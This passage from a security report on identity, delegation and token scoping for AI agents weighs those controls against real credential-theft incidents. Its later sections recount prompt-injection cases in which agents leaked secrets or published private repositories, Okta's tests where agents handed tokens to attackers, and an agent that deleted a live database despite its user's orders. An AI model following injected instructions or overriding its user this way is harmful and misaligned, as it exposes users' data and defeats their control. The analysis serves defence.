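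Signed identities also improve attribution. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each action to the agent that took it. On the code host, a harmful pull request then appears under the coding agent's name instead of the developer's. The signature proves only that the agent's key was used. If other software on the machine could use the same key, the log isn't enough to prove that the agent opened the pull request.

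Knowing which agent took an action does not explain why it did so. In attack B, the log correctly records that the pull request came from the coding agent, but the idea came from a stranger's issue. Booth and colleagues therefore include tracking the origin of prompts and input data among the possible subjects of NIST's project. An investigator would need that record to trace the pull request back to the issue and the account that posted it.

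An identity also does not show that an agent is behaving as intended. *AI Identity* describes workload identity as authenticating "the container and not the content", because it establishes which process is running but not what the process will do next. Meunier and Major likewise say that their signatures do not show that an agent is harmless or that anyone authorised its request. After the coding agent has read the attacker's issue, it keeps its name and key and can go on renewing its certificate.

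### Gatekeepers

A service that can verify agents can also turn away every agent it does not recognise. If many websites did this, a few large operators and registries could in effect decide whose agents may use the web. A small developer's agent might be blocked even if it behaved well. *AI Identity* lists a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents. Hardt similarly worries that services could make access depend on which company's agent a person uses.

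Web Bot Auth partly addresses this by requiring no approval. Anyone with a web address can publish a key and start signing, and the two sides need no previous relationship. Drake's registry is less reassuring. The draft recommends that the registry's governing body represent many interests, but leaves the membership and rules to a body that does not yet exist. It also requires organisations that issue identities under their own domains to deposit daily copies of their identity data with that body.

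Hardt's answer is to withhold this information from the service. In AAuth's person-server modes, a service learns whom the agent acts for but not which product or provider is behind it. A person can switch agents and keep the same account and history. The protection is only partial if the service leaves its decisions to a separate access server, because that server still sees the agent's identity token, which names the provider, and could favour one vendor over another. Where the protection is complete, the service cannot block a product it knows to be faulty, because it would need the same information that would let it discriminate unfairly. A service can also still choose which person servers to trust, so gatekeeping may shift to that choice.

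These replies show that signed identity does not require a central gatekeeper, but websites could still create one. A newly published key has no reputation, and Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned visitors. Their draft also allows a proxy in front of many sites to check signatures, which could give the proxy's operator influence over all of them. Cloudflare, Meunier's employer, runs such a service.

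The objection has little force inside a company, where the system exists to decide which agents may reach a private repository. It is much stronger for public pages that any browser can read. To avoid overload, a website could limit unsigned agents to fewer requests instead of blocking them, and require a verified identity only for actions that can do harm, such as posting or buying.

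## Passing limited authority from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

A signed identity lets the code host recognise the coding agent but does not show how much of the developer's authority the agent may use. The developer may intend the agent to fix one bug in one repository, and the agent may pass part of that job to a second agent. Each agent should get only the access its part of the job requires, and the code host should be able to check this.

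### An agent with its user's token

Suppose a developer who can read and change 30 repositories asks an agent to fix a bug in one of them, and the agent logs in with the developer's personal access token. The agent can then read and change all 30, because the code host receives only the token and checks each request against the developer's permissions. The host's logs also attribute the agent's actions to the developer, as happens with any borrowed credential.

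*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates a developer is indistinguishable from the developer within the rights that the token grants. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it acts for the developer.

Excessive access and missing attribution are separate problems. An issuer could give the agent an impersonation token for one repository, which would limit the damage but still attribute it to the developer. The issuer could also give it a delegation token that names the agent but still covers all 30 repositories.

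### Token Exchange from user to sub-agent

Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another at the issuer. Suppose an agent called `bug-fixer` asks a second agent, `code-search`, to find the code relevant to a bug report. For simplicity, assume the code host and the cloud service both accept tokens from the company's issuer.

1. The harness sends the issuer two tokens. The subject token identifies the developer, and the actor token identifies `bug-fixer`. The harness also states the audience, which is the service where it will use the new token, and the scope it needs.
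2. The issuer checks both tokens, applies its policy and returns a new token that names the developer and `bug-fixer`.
3. To pass on the search, the harness makes a second exchange. It sends the token from step 2 as the subject token and `code-search`'s own token as the actor token, and asks for read access only.
4. `code-search` presents the resulting token to the code host, which lets it read the `shop` repository and refuses any attempt to write.

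| Token | Subject (`sub`) | Actor (`act`) | Audience | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | `developer` | None | Code host and cloud service | Read and write all 30 repositories; run tests |
| The agent's | `developer` | `bug-fixer` | Code host | Read issues; read and write `shop` |
| The sub-agent's | `developer` | `code-search`, with `bug-fixer` nested inside | Code host | Read `shop` |

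The actor field in the last token looks like this:

`"act": {"sub": "code-search", "act": {"sub": "bug-fixer"}}`

The outer name is the current actor, and the inner name is the agent that acted before it.

An example from Surapani and colleagues shows why an agent must pass on the limits of its authority along with a task. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden instructions to make a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. If the sub-agent had held only a token derived from the user's read-only permission, the service would have refused.

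In Token Exchange, the issuer's policy determines what the new token permits. The standard does not require the new scope to be a subset of the old one, and it lets the issuer decide whether to name the actor. A badly configured issuer could give `code-search` write access to every repository, or return a token that names only the developer.

The harness can also request too much by accident. Jones and colleagues define the requested access as every combination of the listed scopes and services. A single request for "read" and "write" at the code host and the cloud service therefore covers four rights, even if the agent needs to write at only one of them. Separate requests for each service avoid this.

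Exchanging a token normally leaves the old one valid, so the narrower token gives no protection if the sub-agent can also obtain the broader one. The standard also creates no lasting link between the two, so if the company revokes the developer's original token, the tokens derived from it may keep working until they expire, unless the issuer has its own way of cancelling them. The issuer should also make the caller authenticate, because otherwise anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

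The nested names are weaker evidence than they appear. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over successive exchanges. In the first version of their draft, they wrote that earlier actors "remain informational only". An agent that exchanges its own token twice can appear in the chain twice.

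Their draft defines six profiles. Some disclose the whole chain, and others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the lack of a consistent way to name the acting agent across token types. Until services and issuers agree on such rules, a service should base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the scope, and treat the rest of the chain as a clue for investigators.

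### Tokens that can only get narrower

With some tokens, the holder can add restrictions without asking the issuer but cannot remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such tokens built from HMAC, a keyed hash that computes a short value from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute the right value without the key.

Suppose the code host gives the harness a macaroon for all 30 repositories. The code host chooses an identifier and computes a signature with a root key K, which it never shares:

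**s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)**

The harness receives the identifier and s₀. Before it gives the agent access, it adds a restriction and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

**s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = shop")**

The agent's macaroon contains the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. To remove the restriction, the agent would have to present s₀, which it cannot compute from s₁. The agent can still add a restriction for its sub-agent, such as "operation = read", by using s₁ as the next key.

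When the sub-agent makes a request, the code host repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the token's signature. It then checks that the request meets every restriction in the token. If an agent adds "repository = payments" to a token already limited to `shop`, the token permits nothing, because no request can meet both restrictions.

Each holder can therefore narrow a macaroon without calling the issuer, and no intermediate agent can remove the earlier restrictions. But the harness has to add the restriction. If it passes on the original macaroon, the agent gets access to all 30 repositories. Macaroons are also bearer tokens. Only the target service can verify them, because only it knows K, but Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that other parties could verify.

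Revocation is harder because holders can pass on copies with narrower permissions that the issuer has never seen. South notes that there is no clear way to cancel such copies immediately. Birgisson and colleagues suggest macaroons that last only seconds, or a restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service, which brings back a network call. South also proposes limiting how many operations a credential allows. A token for one pull request could not open a hundred, even if it were revoked late, but the service would have to count each token's uses.

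Madden (2024) describes how OAuth systems can treat scope, audience and expiry as macaroon restrictions. If a holder adds an earlier expiry, that one applies. He also lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons. This matters to the coding agent's company because it depends on outside services.

### Signed chains of permission

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes that a person sign a token stating the agent's identity, the target service, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The agent can sign a narrower token for a sub-agent and link it to the agent's own token. The service checks the signatures and confirms that no token grants more than the one before it. It can also request proof that the sub-agent controls the identity in its token. Any service that can find the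 public keys can make these checks.

In one example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of USD 5,000. The coordinator issues a flight agent a token that lets it hold tickets worth up to USD 1,500, but not pay for them. Once the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator revokes that token and issues one that permits payment.

Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that what counts as a narrower grant depends on the type of service. Limits can also add up. If the coordinator gave USD 1,500 to each of four booking agents, every grant would be within the budget, but together the agents could spend USD 6,000. To enforce the overall limit, somebody has to track total spending across all the services. Subramanian and Sengupta also accept the delay of an online check so that services do not miss revocations.

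*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes attacks on a prototype delegation chain built for the study. Four parties handled a medical reimbursement with synthetic data, and each signed its requests to the next. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including replayed requests and altered amounts. The remaining attack tested only the path check. The researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope passed to the hospital's agent, and the check accepted the change because it verified the order of the participants and the destination but did not compare the scopes.

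In a separate test, a malicious hospital agent raised the maximum payment from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000. Every check passed because the parties that created or verified the authorization record shared one HMAC key, which let the hospital agent rewrite the record. Macaroons also use HMAC but avoid this weakness because only the target service holds the root key. A chain of signatures limits authority only if the service compares the scopes and no intermediate agent can recreate an earlier grant.

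South and colleagues modelled authenticated and auditable delegation from people to agents in a separate 2025 paper. Donno and colleagues say the model establishes where authority originated but only partly supports chains of several agents.

An agent that receives a task must also decide how many of the earlier signatures to check. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) compares checking only the previous sender's signature with checking every signature back to the user. Each message includes a hash of the one before it, so the full check reveals changes to earlier messages. An agent that checks only the previous sender's signature has to trust that sender's account of the earlier messages.

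A credential also may not prove that both sides agreed to a delegation. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) has the parent and the child sign each link in the delegation chain. In its test, verification rejected a claim that only the child had signed. Adding the evidence raised the average completion time over 30 tasks from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds, about 5%.

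### Permission from a person or a company

Every chain of delegation must start with someone entitled to grant access. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, that person is the developer, who signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate identifies the agent's key by its thumbprint and sets a minimum level of protection for that key. It also specifies which services and actions are permitted, which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the permission ends.

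A passkey normally signs a challenge from a website. Ganesan uses the hash of the mandate as the challenge, so existing passkeys can sign it. If somebody alters the mandate afterwards, its hash no longer matches the signature. An agent that may delegate can give a sub-agent a mandate that covers the same or fewer services and actions, expires no later than its own, and has no weaker protection for the key.

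The developer reads a plain-language summary, but the passkey signs a hash of the mandate. If faulty or malicious software displayed "fix one bug in `shop`" and hashed a mandate for all 30 repositories, the signature would still be valid. The model must therefore have no control over the software that produces the summary. Summarizing a mandate is difficult even with reliable software because, as Surapani and colleagues note, nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for people.

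South describes a similar arrangement for purchases in Google's Agent Payments Protocol. An "intent mandate" records the user's instructions, and a "cart mandate" approves a particular purchase. For a task the user has authorised in advance, the agent can create the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions.

A company may prefer to decide centrally which applications its agents can reach. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets the company's identity provider broker this access. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.)

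1. The developer logs in through the identity provider, and the harness receives a signed statement of the developer's identity.
2. The harness exchanges the statement for a grant addressed to the code host's issuer. The identity provider refuses if company policy does not allow the connection.
3. The harness presents the grant to the code host's issuer and receives an access token.

The company can then stop new access in one place, and the developer does not have to approve each connection. Ganesan reports that identity providers have adopted the method for agents and that the Model Context Protocol uses it for company-managed access. But the grant is based on the developer's login session and contains no evidence about the agent's key or machine. Ganesan proposes supplying the agent's identity as the actor token in step 2.

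### Forwarding a received token

An agent often reaches a service, such as a code host, through a tool server. In the simplest design, the server forwards the agent's token to the code host, but this requires both to accept the same token. A hostile tool server could then do anything at the code host that the token permits, including actions the agent never requested. Even with an honest server, the code host would receive only the agent's token and could not identify the server as the sender.

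A tool server should also reject tokens issued for other services. Otherwise, any of those services can use a token it received from the agent to log in to the tool server as the agent.

The Model Context Protocol's draft authorization rules explicitly forbid this kind of forwarding. Clients must name the intended server when they request a token, and servers must check that each token was issued for them. This check works only if the issuer records the intended server as the token's audience.

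Token Exchange is a safer way to connect the two services. The tool server authenticates to the issuer and exchanges the agent's token for a new one that is valid for the code host and can have a narrower scope. In the worked example of this exchange by Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute. In October 2025, South noted that the Model Context Protocol had not fully standardized how a tool server logs in to the next service, and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

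### When one agent cannot be verified

Zhou (2026) argues in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. Verification here means proving that an agent ran the model it declared, either through hardware attestation or by rerunning that model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs.

The argument assumes a chain of agents that starts with a trusted person or organisation. It also assumes an attacker who can take over a limited number of agents, create new ones, change their tools and control the network, but cannot compromise the people and organisations in the chain, forge signatures or break the hash functions.

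Suppose the second of four agents in a chain does not commit to reproducible output. An attacker might have replaced its model, and a verifier could not tell by running the declared model again. Rerunning the third and fourth agents would only prove that they correctly processed the input they received, so it would still be uncertain whether the second agent's output came from the declared model.

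This follows from the assumptions, but it applies only to the origin of results, not to permissions. The code host can still verify that `code-search` may only read `shop`, whichever model the sub-agent runs. A gap in the chain also does not make the final result wrong, since a person can review and test a fix without knowing which model wrote it. Even complete verification would not stop attack B, and neither would attestation.

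Zhou recommends using more reproducible models in the middle of a chain, or adding a checkpoint such as human review, attestation or a second run. Among nine models from seven providers, the similarity between repeated outputs ranged from 0.169 to 0.987, where 1 means identical.

Rerunning a model to check its output gives especially weak evidence when the output is prose. Zhou lowers the similarity score needed to pass to 0.10 for prose, but outputs from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.114, so a substituted model could often pass on this measure alone. Zhou combines it with three other measures to improve detection.

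### A token for one repository

Suppose `shop` is public and most of the company's other 29 repositories are private. If the agent holds a token for `shop` alone, both kinds of attack can do less harm.

| Attack | With the developer's own token | With a token for `shop` only |
|---|---|---|
| A: the attacker steals the token | The attacker can read and change all 30 repositories | The attacker can read and change `shop` |
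| B: injected text tells the agent to publish a private file | The agent can read the file and copy it into a public pull request | The code host refuses to let the agent read the file |
| B: injected text tells the agent to hide a weakness in its next fix | The agent can push the fix to `shop` | The agent can still push the fix to `shop` |

The token's scope limits attack B because the code host applies it to every request, no matter who prompted the agent to make it. Even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, it cannot use this token to open another repository. Ganesan traces a 2025 leak through GitHub's MCP server to the lack of such a limit, since the agent's single token covered every repository its user could reach.

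The limit holds only if the agent can't get access another way. If the developer's personal token is still in a configuration file on the same machine, the model can run a command that uses it. The company therefore has to keep that token inaccessible to the agent as well as issue a new credential.

Some tasks also need more than one repository. If a bug in the public `shop` repository involves a private library, the agent needs to read the library and write to `shop`, and injected text can make it copy private code into `shop`. Separate tokens do not help if the same agent can use both. Giving the library token only to `code-search` helps only partly, because the sub-agent's answer may contain private code that `bug-fixer` then publishes. It would be safer to let the agent write its fix only to a private copy of `shop`, and have a person review the fix and move it to the public repository.

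## Recorded credential thefts and misuses, tested against the controls

Records of real attacks show which of these controls would have helped. In most of the thefts, the thieves copied credentials from a supplier's cloud account, a build system or a developer's disk, so they did not need to manipulate a model. In the clearest case of misuse, the agent kept its token and used it as the attacker wanted.

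### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, 700 companies

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to each company's other systems, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support tickets. Anyone who stole those tokens could get into the connected systems of hundreds of companies without attacking any of the companies directly.

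According to Salesloft's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the thieves got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took Drift's tokens (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data, which they searched for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first recorded use.

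Cloudflare, one of the victims, reported that the thief entered its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records and learning the system's limits (Cloudflare, 2025). On 17 August the thief logged in at 11:11:23 and had copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases by 11:15:18. Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August.

A 15-minute token would have interrupted the days of preparation but not necessarily the theft. Login and download together took 235 seconds, and a 15-minute token stolen at a random moment stays valid for at least that long about 74% of the time. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for such connections every week. The thief was active at Cloudflare for about four and a half days before finishing the download, so there is about a 65% chance that a weekly replacement would have fallen in that period.

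Short lifetimes would have done more to protect the credentials inside the stolen data. Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys and logs into support tickets, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. If those tokens had lasted only minutes, most would have expired long before the thief read the tickets. On 9 August the thief had tested another token, which belonged to a Cloudflare customer and came from an unknown source, and found that it no longer worked.

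Okta, which sells login software, was also a Drift customer, and the thieves tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta had told Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved network addresses. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares Okta with Zscaler, another security company, which lost customer data. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left its token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. It revoked the token at Salesforce's first alert, a week after the thefts had ended.

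This comparison is unusually informative because the same thieves tried the same kind of token on both companies. It also complicates Anthropic's preference for controls that make an attack impossible, because a control that may only have made this attack tedious was enough to stop thieves who had hundreds of easier targets. The thieves had been inside Drift's own cloud environment and might have been able to send requests from an approved address there, but Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that they made only a short burst of attempts and were "not persistent".

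Okta, which sells DPoP support, also argues that DPoP would have stopped the reuse of stolen tokens. That is true only if Drift would have kept the private keys separate from the tokens. With hardware-bound keys, the attackers would have had to request every signature from inside Drift's environment, which would have slowed them and given Salesloft more chances to notice.

A signed identity would have changed little, because Salesforce already recorded the requests under Drift's own connection. A narrower scope would have helped more, since a chat agent that creates support cases does not obviously need permission to export all of a company's cases. The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection, but these gave access only to the Google accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

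A similar theft began in late October 2025, when thieves compromised Gainsight, another supplier with access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and reused its tokens. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta again escaped and that, before the attacks, both suppliers had published the network addresses they used. Other customers could therefore have set the same restriction, though CyberScoop describes the work as manual and slow.

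### Nx: a publishing token and thousands of developer credentials

Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about 6 million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In August 2025 an attacker stole the token Nx used to publish there and released versions of Nx that stole credentials from the people who installed them.

The first theft exploited an automatic check that the Nx team added on 21 August. The check printed the title of each pull request, and the build system would run any commands in the title. The team withdrew the check the next day, but it remained on older branches of the code. On 24 August, the attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. The check ran with a temporary token that could write to the repository, and the attacker used this token to start Nx's publishing process with an altered script, which sent the npm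 token to an outside address.

The times in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), a copy of Nx's security advisory, show that the attacker waited about two days after the theft before publishing the first malicious version at 6:32 p.m. on 26 August. A user reported it two hours later. At 10:44 p.m., about 54 hours after the theft, npm removed the packages and stopped further publishing.

If the npm token had expired after 15 minutes, it would have been useless to this attacker on 26 August, but a better-prepared attacker could have published the malicious versions as soon as the script ran. Limiting the check's GitHub token to read-only access would have stopped the theft earlier, because the attacker could not have started the publishing process. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner explains that GitHub gave this token write access because the repository still had an old default setting.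 GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but had not changed existing ones.

Nx also had a form of signed identity. Its recent genuine releases carried provenance, a signed statement of which build system produced them. The malicious versions had none, which helped the team work out that they had not come from its normal process. The signatures did not prevent the attack, because npm accepted unsigned versions and developers' machines installed them.

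Nx has since stopped using npm tokens. Its build system now proves its identity to npm for each release, and a team member must approve the release with a second login factor. The approval matters because the attacker's altered script ran inside Nx's own publishing process. A script running there could probably have published under the process's verified identity without stealing a credential.

The second theft took place on developers' machines, where the malicious versions collected GitHub and npm tokens, environment variables and other secrets, then used the developer's GitHub login to post them in a new public repository. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half still worked when it checked.

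Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken the repositories down. Almost 80% still worked by the next evening, and the share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. Over 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its findings. Many developers did not know they were victims, and most of the more than 50 large organisations Wiz contacted first learned of the leak from Wiz.

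On 28 August attackers used the leaked GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 11,168 working secrets. This is the best field evidence for expiry in any of the incidents, because tokens that lasted minutes would have expired by then unless the attackers could renew them. But the malware could instead have made the repositories public during the original infection, while it still had access to each developer's login.

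For the same reason, hardware-bound keys would have helped only partly. They would have stopped the attackers from copying GitHub credentials off the developer's machine, but the malware could still have acted through the developer's tools, as it did when it posted the stolen data. Tokens without permission to change a repository's visibility would have stopped the second wave of leaks.

Ordinary code that read tokens from known places did most of the damage. The malware also told any AI coding tools it found to search the disk for useful files, which attracted much attention but contributed little. GitGuardian found the requested list of files on only 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried this, and some tools refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets among the 20,000 files that victims lost this way.

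### Shai-Hulud: stolen tokens that spread the theft

Shai-Hulud is a worm that steals a developer's npm token, uses it to add itself to the developer's other packages, and spreads when people install them. The 2025 attackers also used build systems to send secrets out of compromised repositories and made private repositories public, according to Datadog Security Labs. The software company Elastic reports that one of its build processes ran a later version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, and published data to a public GitHub repository. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes another wave on 11 May 2026, which arrived through packages connected with TanStack, a widely used collection of web-development tools.

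The wave of 4 August 2026 began with the maintainer of `keyv`, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that the attackers used stolen npm credentials to infect every other package the maintainer could publish. *Tracking Shai-Hulud*, by the security news service OffSeq, reports that the attack spread to over 400 packages in four hours.

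At that speed, a token's lifetime matters less than whether a working token is present when the worm arrives. Ganesan describes the stolen publishing tokens as long-lived and usable from any machine, so a developer who had not published for months could still spread the worm. With 15-minute tokens, the worm could spread only from machines where somebody had just logged in to publish, or from build systems that fetch a new token for each release. A token limited to a single package would have kept the worm out of that developer's other packages.

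This wave also shows a weakness in signed identity more clearly than the Nx attack did. A signature can correctly identify the system that built a package even when the package contains malicious code. Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* reports that the attackers took over the maintainer's GitHub account and put malicious code into the source repository. The project's own release system then built and published the infected versions. OffSeq reports that these versions carried valid provenance, so they looked the same as clean releases.

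### Coding agents in build pipelines

Many projects now run coding agents in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software. The agents may review each pull request, for instance. Ganesan, citing a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which an attacker put instructions in the title of a pull request. Several agents followed them and leaked the repository's secrets through the code host itself. The Nx attacker also needed only a title, but in that attack the build system carried out the instructions, while here a language model did.

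The secrets were in the agents' environment, so the model could access them when following any instruction. Ganesan does not report what attackers did with the secrets or how long they stayed valid. Expiry would have limited later use, but anyone watching the pull request could have copied a secret within seconds. If the pipeline had kept the keys in separate hardware and signed requests for the agent, the model would have had no secret to post. That works only for services that accept signed requests. If a build needs an ordinary API key, the pipeline can still keep it away from the agent that reads pull requests.

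Ganesan also summarises related attacks from 2025 and 2026. In some, the name of a branch caused a coding agent to send out its token. In others, settings files in a repository switched off the prompts that ask users whether they trust the repository. Those prompts ran inside the program they were meant to restrain and took their settings from files an attacker could write.

### GitHub's MCP server: misuse without theft

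In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported a GitHub attack that closely matches attack B. As Ganesan describes it, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent reached GitHub through an MCP server, using a single token that covered every repository the user could open.

Nobody stole the token, so neither a shorter lifetime nor a hardware-bound key would have helped. A verified identity would only have linked the harmful requests to the right agent. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

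### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes Okta's tests of how agents handle credentials they can read. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and take instructions through a chat app such as Telegram. SC Media reports that the tests ran for several months.

| Model | Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual restrictions | The agent had to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business | It put its email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens in the email field |
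| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The agent had to act as a helpdesk administrator; its user had earlier given it standing access to some stored passwords | It sent a Wi-Fi password to the attacker over Telegram |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The attacker controlled the user's Telegram account | It showed an OAuth token on the computer's screen and, after a reset, sent the attacker a screenshot |
| Not named | The agent received a request for the refresh token of a test Gmail account | It gave the token, then warned that the user should revoke it |

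Kirk and Daly do not publish the number of trials, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how often. They also report refusals by agents running on Claude models, which often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. Okta sells identity controls for agents, which gives it a reason to emphasise the failures.

The most telling result is that the model warned about the Gmail token only after the token was in the chat. Because this was a refresh token, short-lived access tokens would have given little protection. The warning would help an honest user who acted on it at once, but an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account, as in the screenshot test, would have received it instead.

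Hardware-bound keys would have left the agents with no usable OAuth or GitHub credential to reveal. They would not have protected the Wi-Fi password, which is a shared secret that a device must be able to read. An attacker who controlled the Telegram account could still have told the agent to read the user's mail, without asking for any token.

### The incidents against the controls

The table below evaluates each control on its own. It assumes that the company set the control up properly, that the services involved supported it, and that no older credential was left where the attacker could reach it. It also assumes that tokens last 15 minutes and that scopes cover only what the task needed.

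"Prevented" means the attacker could not have caused the recorded harm with the access they had. "Reduced" means the attacker would have had less time, less reach or more work. The last column gives Ganesan's verdict on the Agent Authenticator, his combined design. He describes these verdicts as qualitative judgements, not measurements.

| Incident | Expiry | Hardware-bound key | Agent identity | Narrow scope | Ganesan's verdict |
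|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Reduced | Not assessed |
| Nx: the publishing token | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Not assessed separately |
| Nx: developers' credentials | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Reduced | Blocked |
| Shai-Hulud | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Reduced | Blocked |
| Comment and Control | Reduced | Prevented | Unchanged | Reduced | Blocked |
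| GitHub MCP injection | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Prevented | Contained |

Narrow scope is the only control that would have helped in every case. Agent identity would have prevented none of the incidents, although it would have made several easier to investigate. These cases cannot show how often each control helps in general, because attacks that a control stops rarely become public. The blocked attempt against Okta during the Drift thefts is an exception.

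Some of the differences from Ganesan's verdicts arise because his design combines several controls with human approval. The disagreement over the Nx developers is more substantial. He expects the design to block the theft because there would be no credentials on disk. That would be true of the agent's credentials, but the malware took whatever it found, including developers' own GitHub logins and API keys for other services. The Agent Authenticator gives the agent new keys but leaves the developer's old tokens on the machine. The design would block the theft only if the developer also moved those tokens into hardware or deleted them, and even then malware could act through tools in which the developer was still logged in.

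Ganesan's conclusion about Shai-Hulud depends on two features, that a person must approve each release and that nobody can use the credentials from another machine. Approval would probably have stopped the automatic spread, since a maintainer would notice a sudden series of requests to publish packages they had not touched. It would have protected `keyv` itself less well, because the malicious code was already in the source repository. A maintainer approving a routine release could have published that code unknowingly, since a request that names only the package and the action would not show the added code.

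The table's entry for the GitHub injection is more favourable to the controls than Ganesan's, which is only "contained". He assumes a mandate that limits the agent to named repositories, where an attacker could still direct it. The table covers only the recorded harm, which was the publication of private files. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented that. If the task had also required a private repository, "contained" would be the better description.

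## Misuse of valid authority

In the GitHub attack, nobody forged or stole anything, and GitHub applied its rules correctly to every request. A short argument shows why better credentials would not have helped:

1. A service that uses all three controls checks that the token is current, that the right key signed the request and that the named agent is calling.
2. In attack B, all three are true, because the real agent sends the request.
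3. The request therefore passes.

A valid credential does not show that an agent is using it for a valid purpose. Agentic Mesh's newsletter post *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* calls what is missing "execution authority", meaning permission for one agent to take one action, in one task, on one set of data.

Valid authority can be misused without an attacker. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that ran a destructive change on a live database on the ninth day of an 11-day project, although its user had repeatedly told it to leave the code alone. The change deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, which the user later restored. The agent's single credential gave it access to both the test and live databases, so no access check blocked the change.

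### Requests that do not pass

The argument depends on those three checks being the only obstacles to a request. A company can add others, and each makes the conclusion false in some cases.

If the scope is narrow, the service refuses some requests even from the genuine agent, as with the token for `shop` alone.

If the issuer refuses to renew a short-lived token after the task ends, the token expires and the agent loses access. This stops an agent that an attacker has told to keep watching a repository for days. It rarely stops the first harmful action, because the agent reads the malicious issue during the task, while the token is still valid.

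The agent cannot send data to a destination it has no route to. The harness may have no key for the attacker's server, and the company's network may block the connection. These barriers hold however often the attacker tries, so they meet Anthropic's test. But the agent must still reach the places its work requires, including a public repository that the attacker can read.

Together, these limits confine attack B to actions that the task needs. The coding agent has to push code to `shop`, so it can push a fix with a hidden weakness. Scope, expiry and network rules cannot block a bad fix without also blocking a good one, because both are the same operation on the same repository. The remaining risk depends on how often a model follows instructions in the attacker's text.

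### Measured success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran for three weeks with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to steer 13 models through injected text, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

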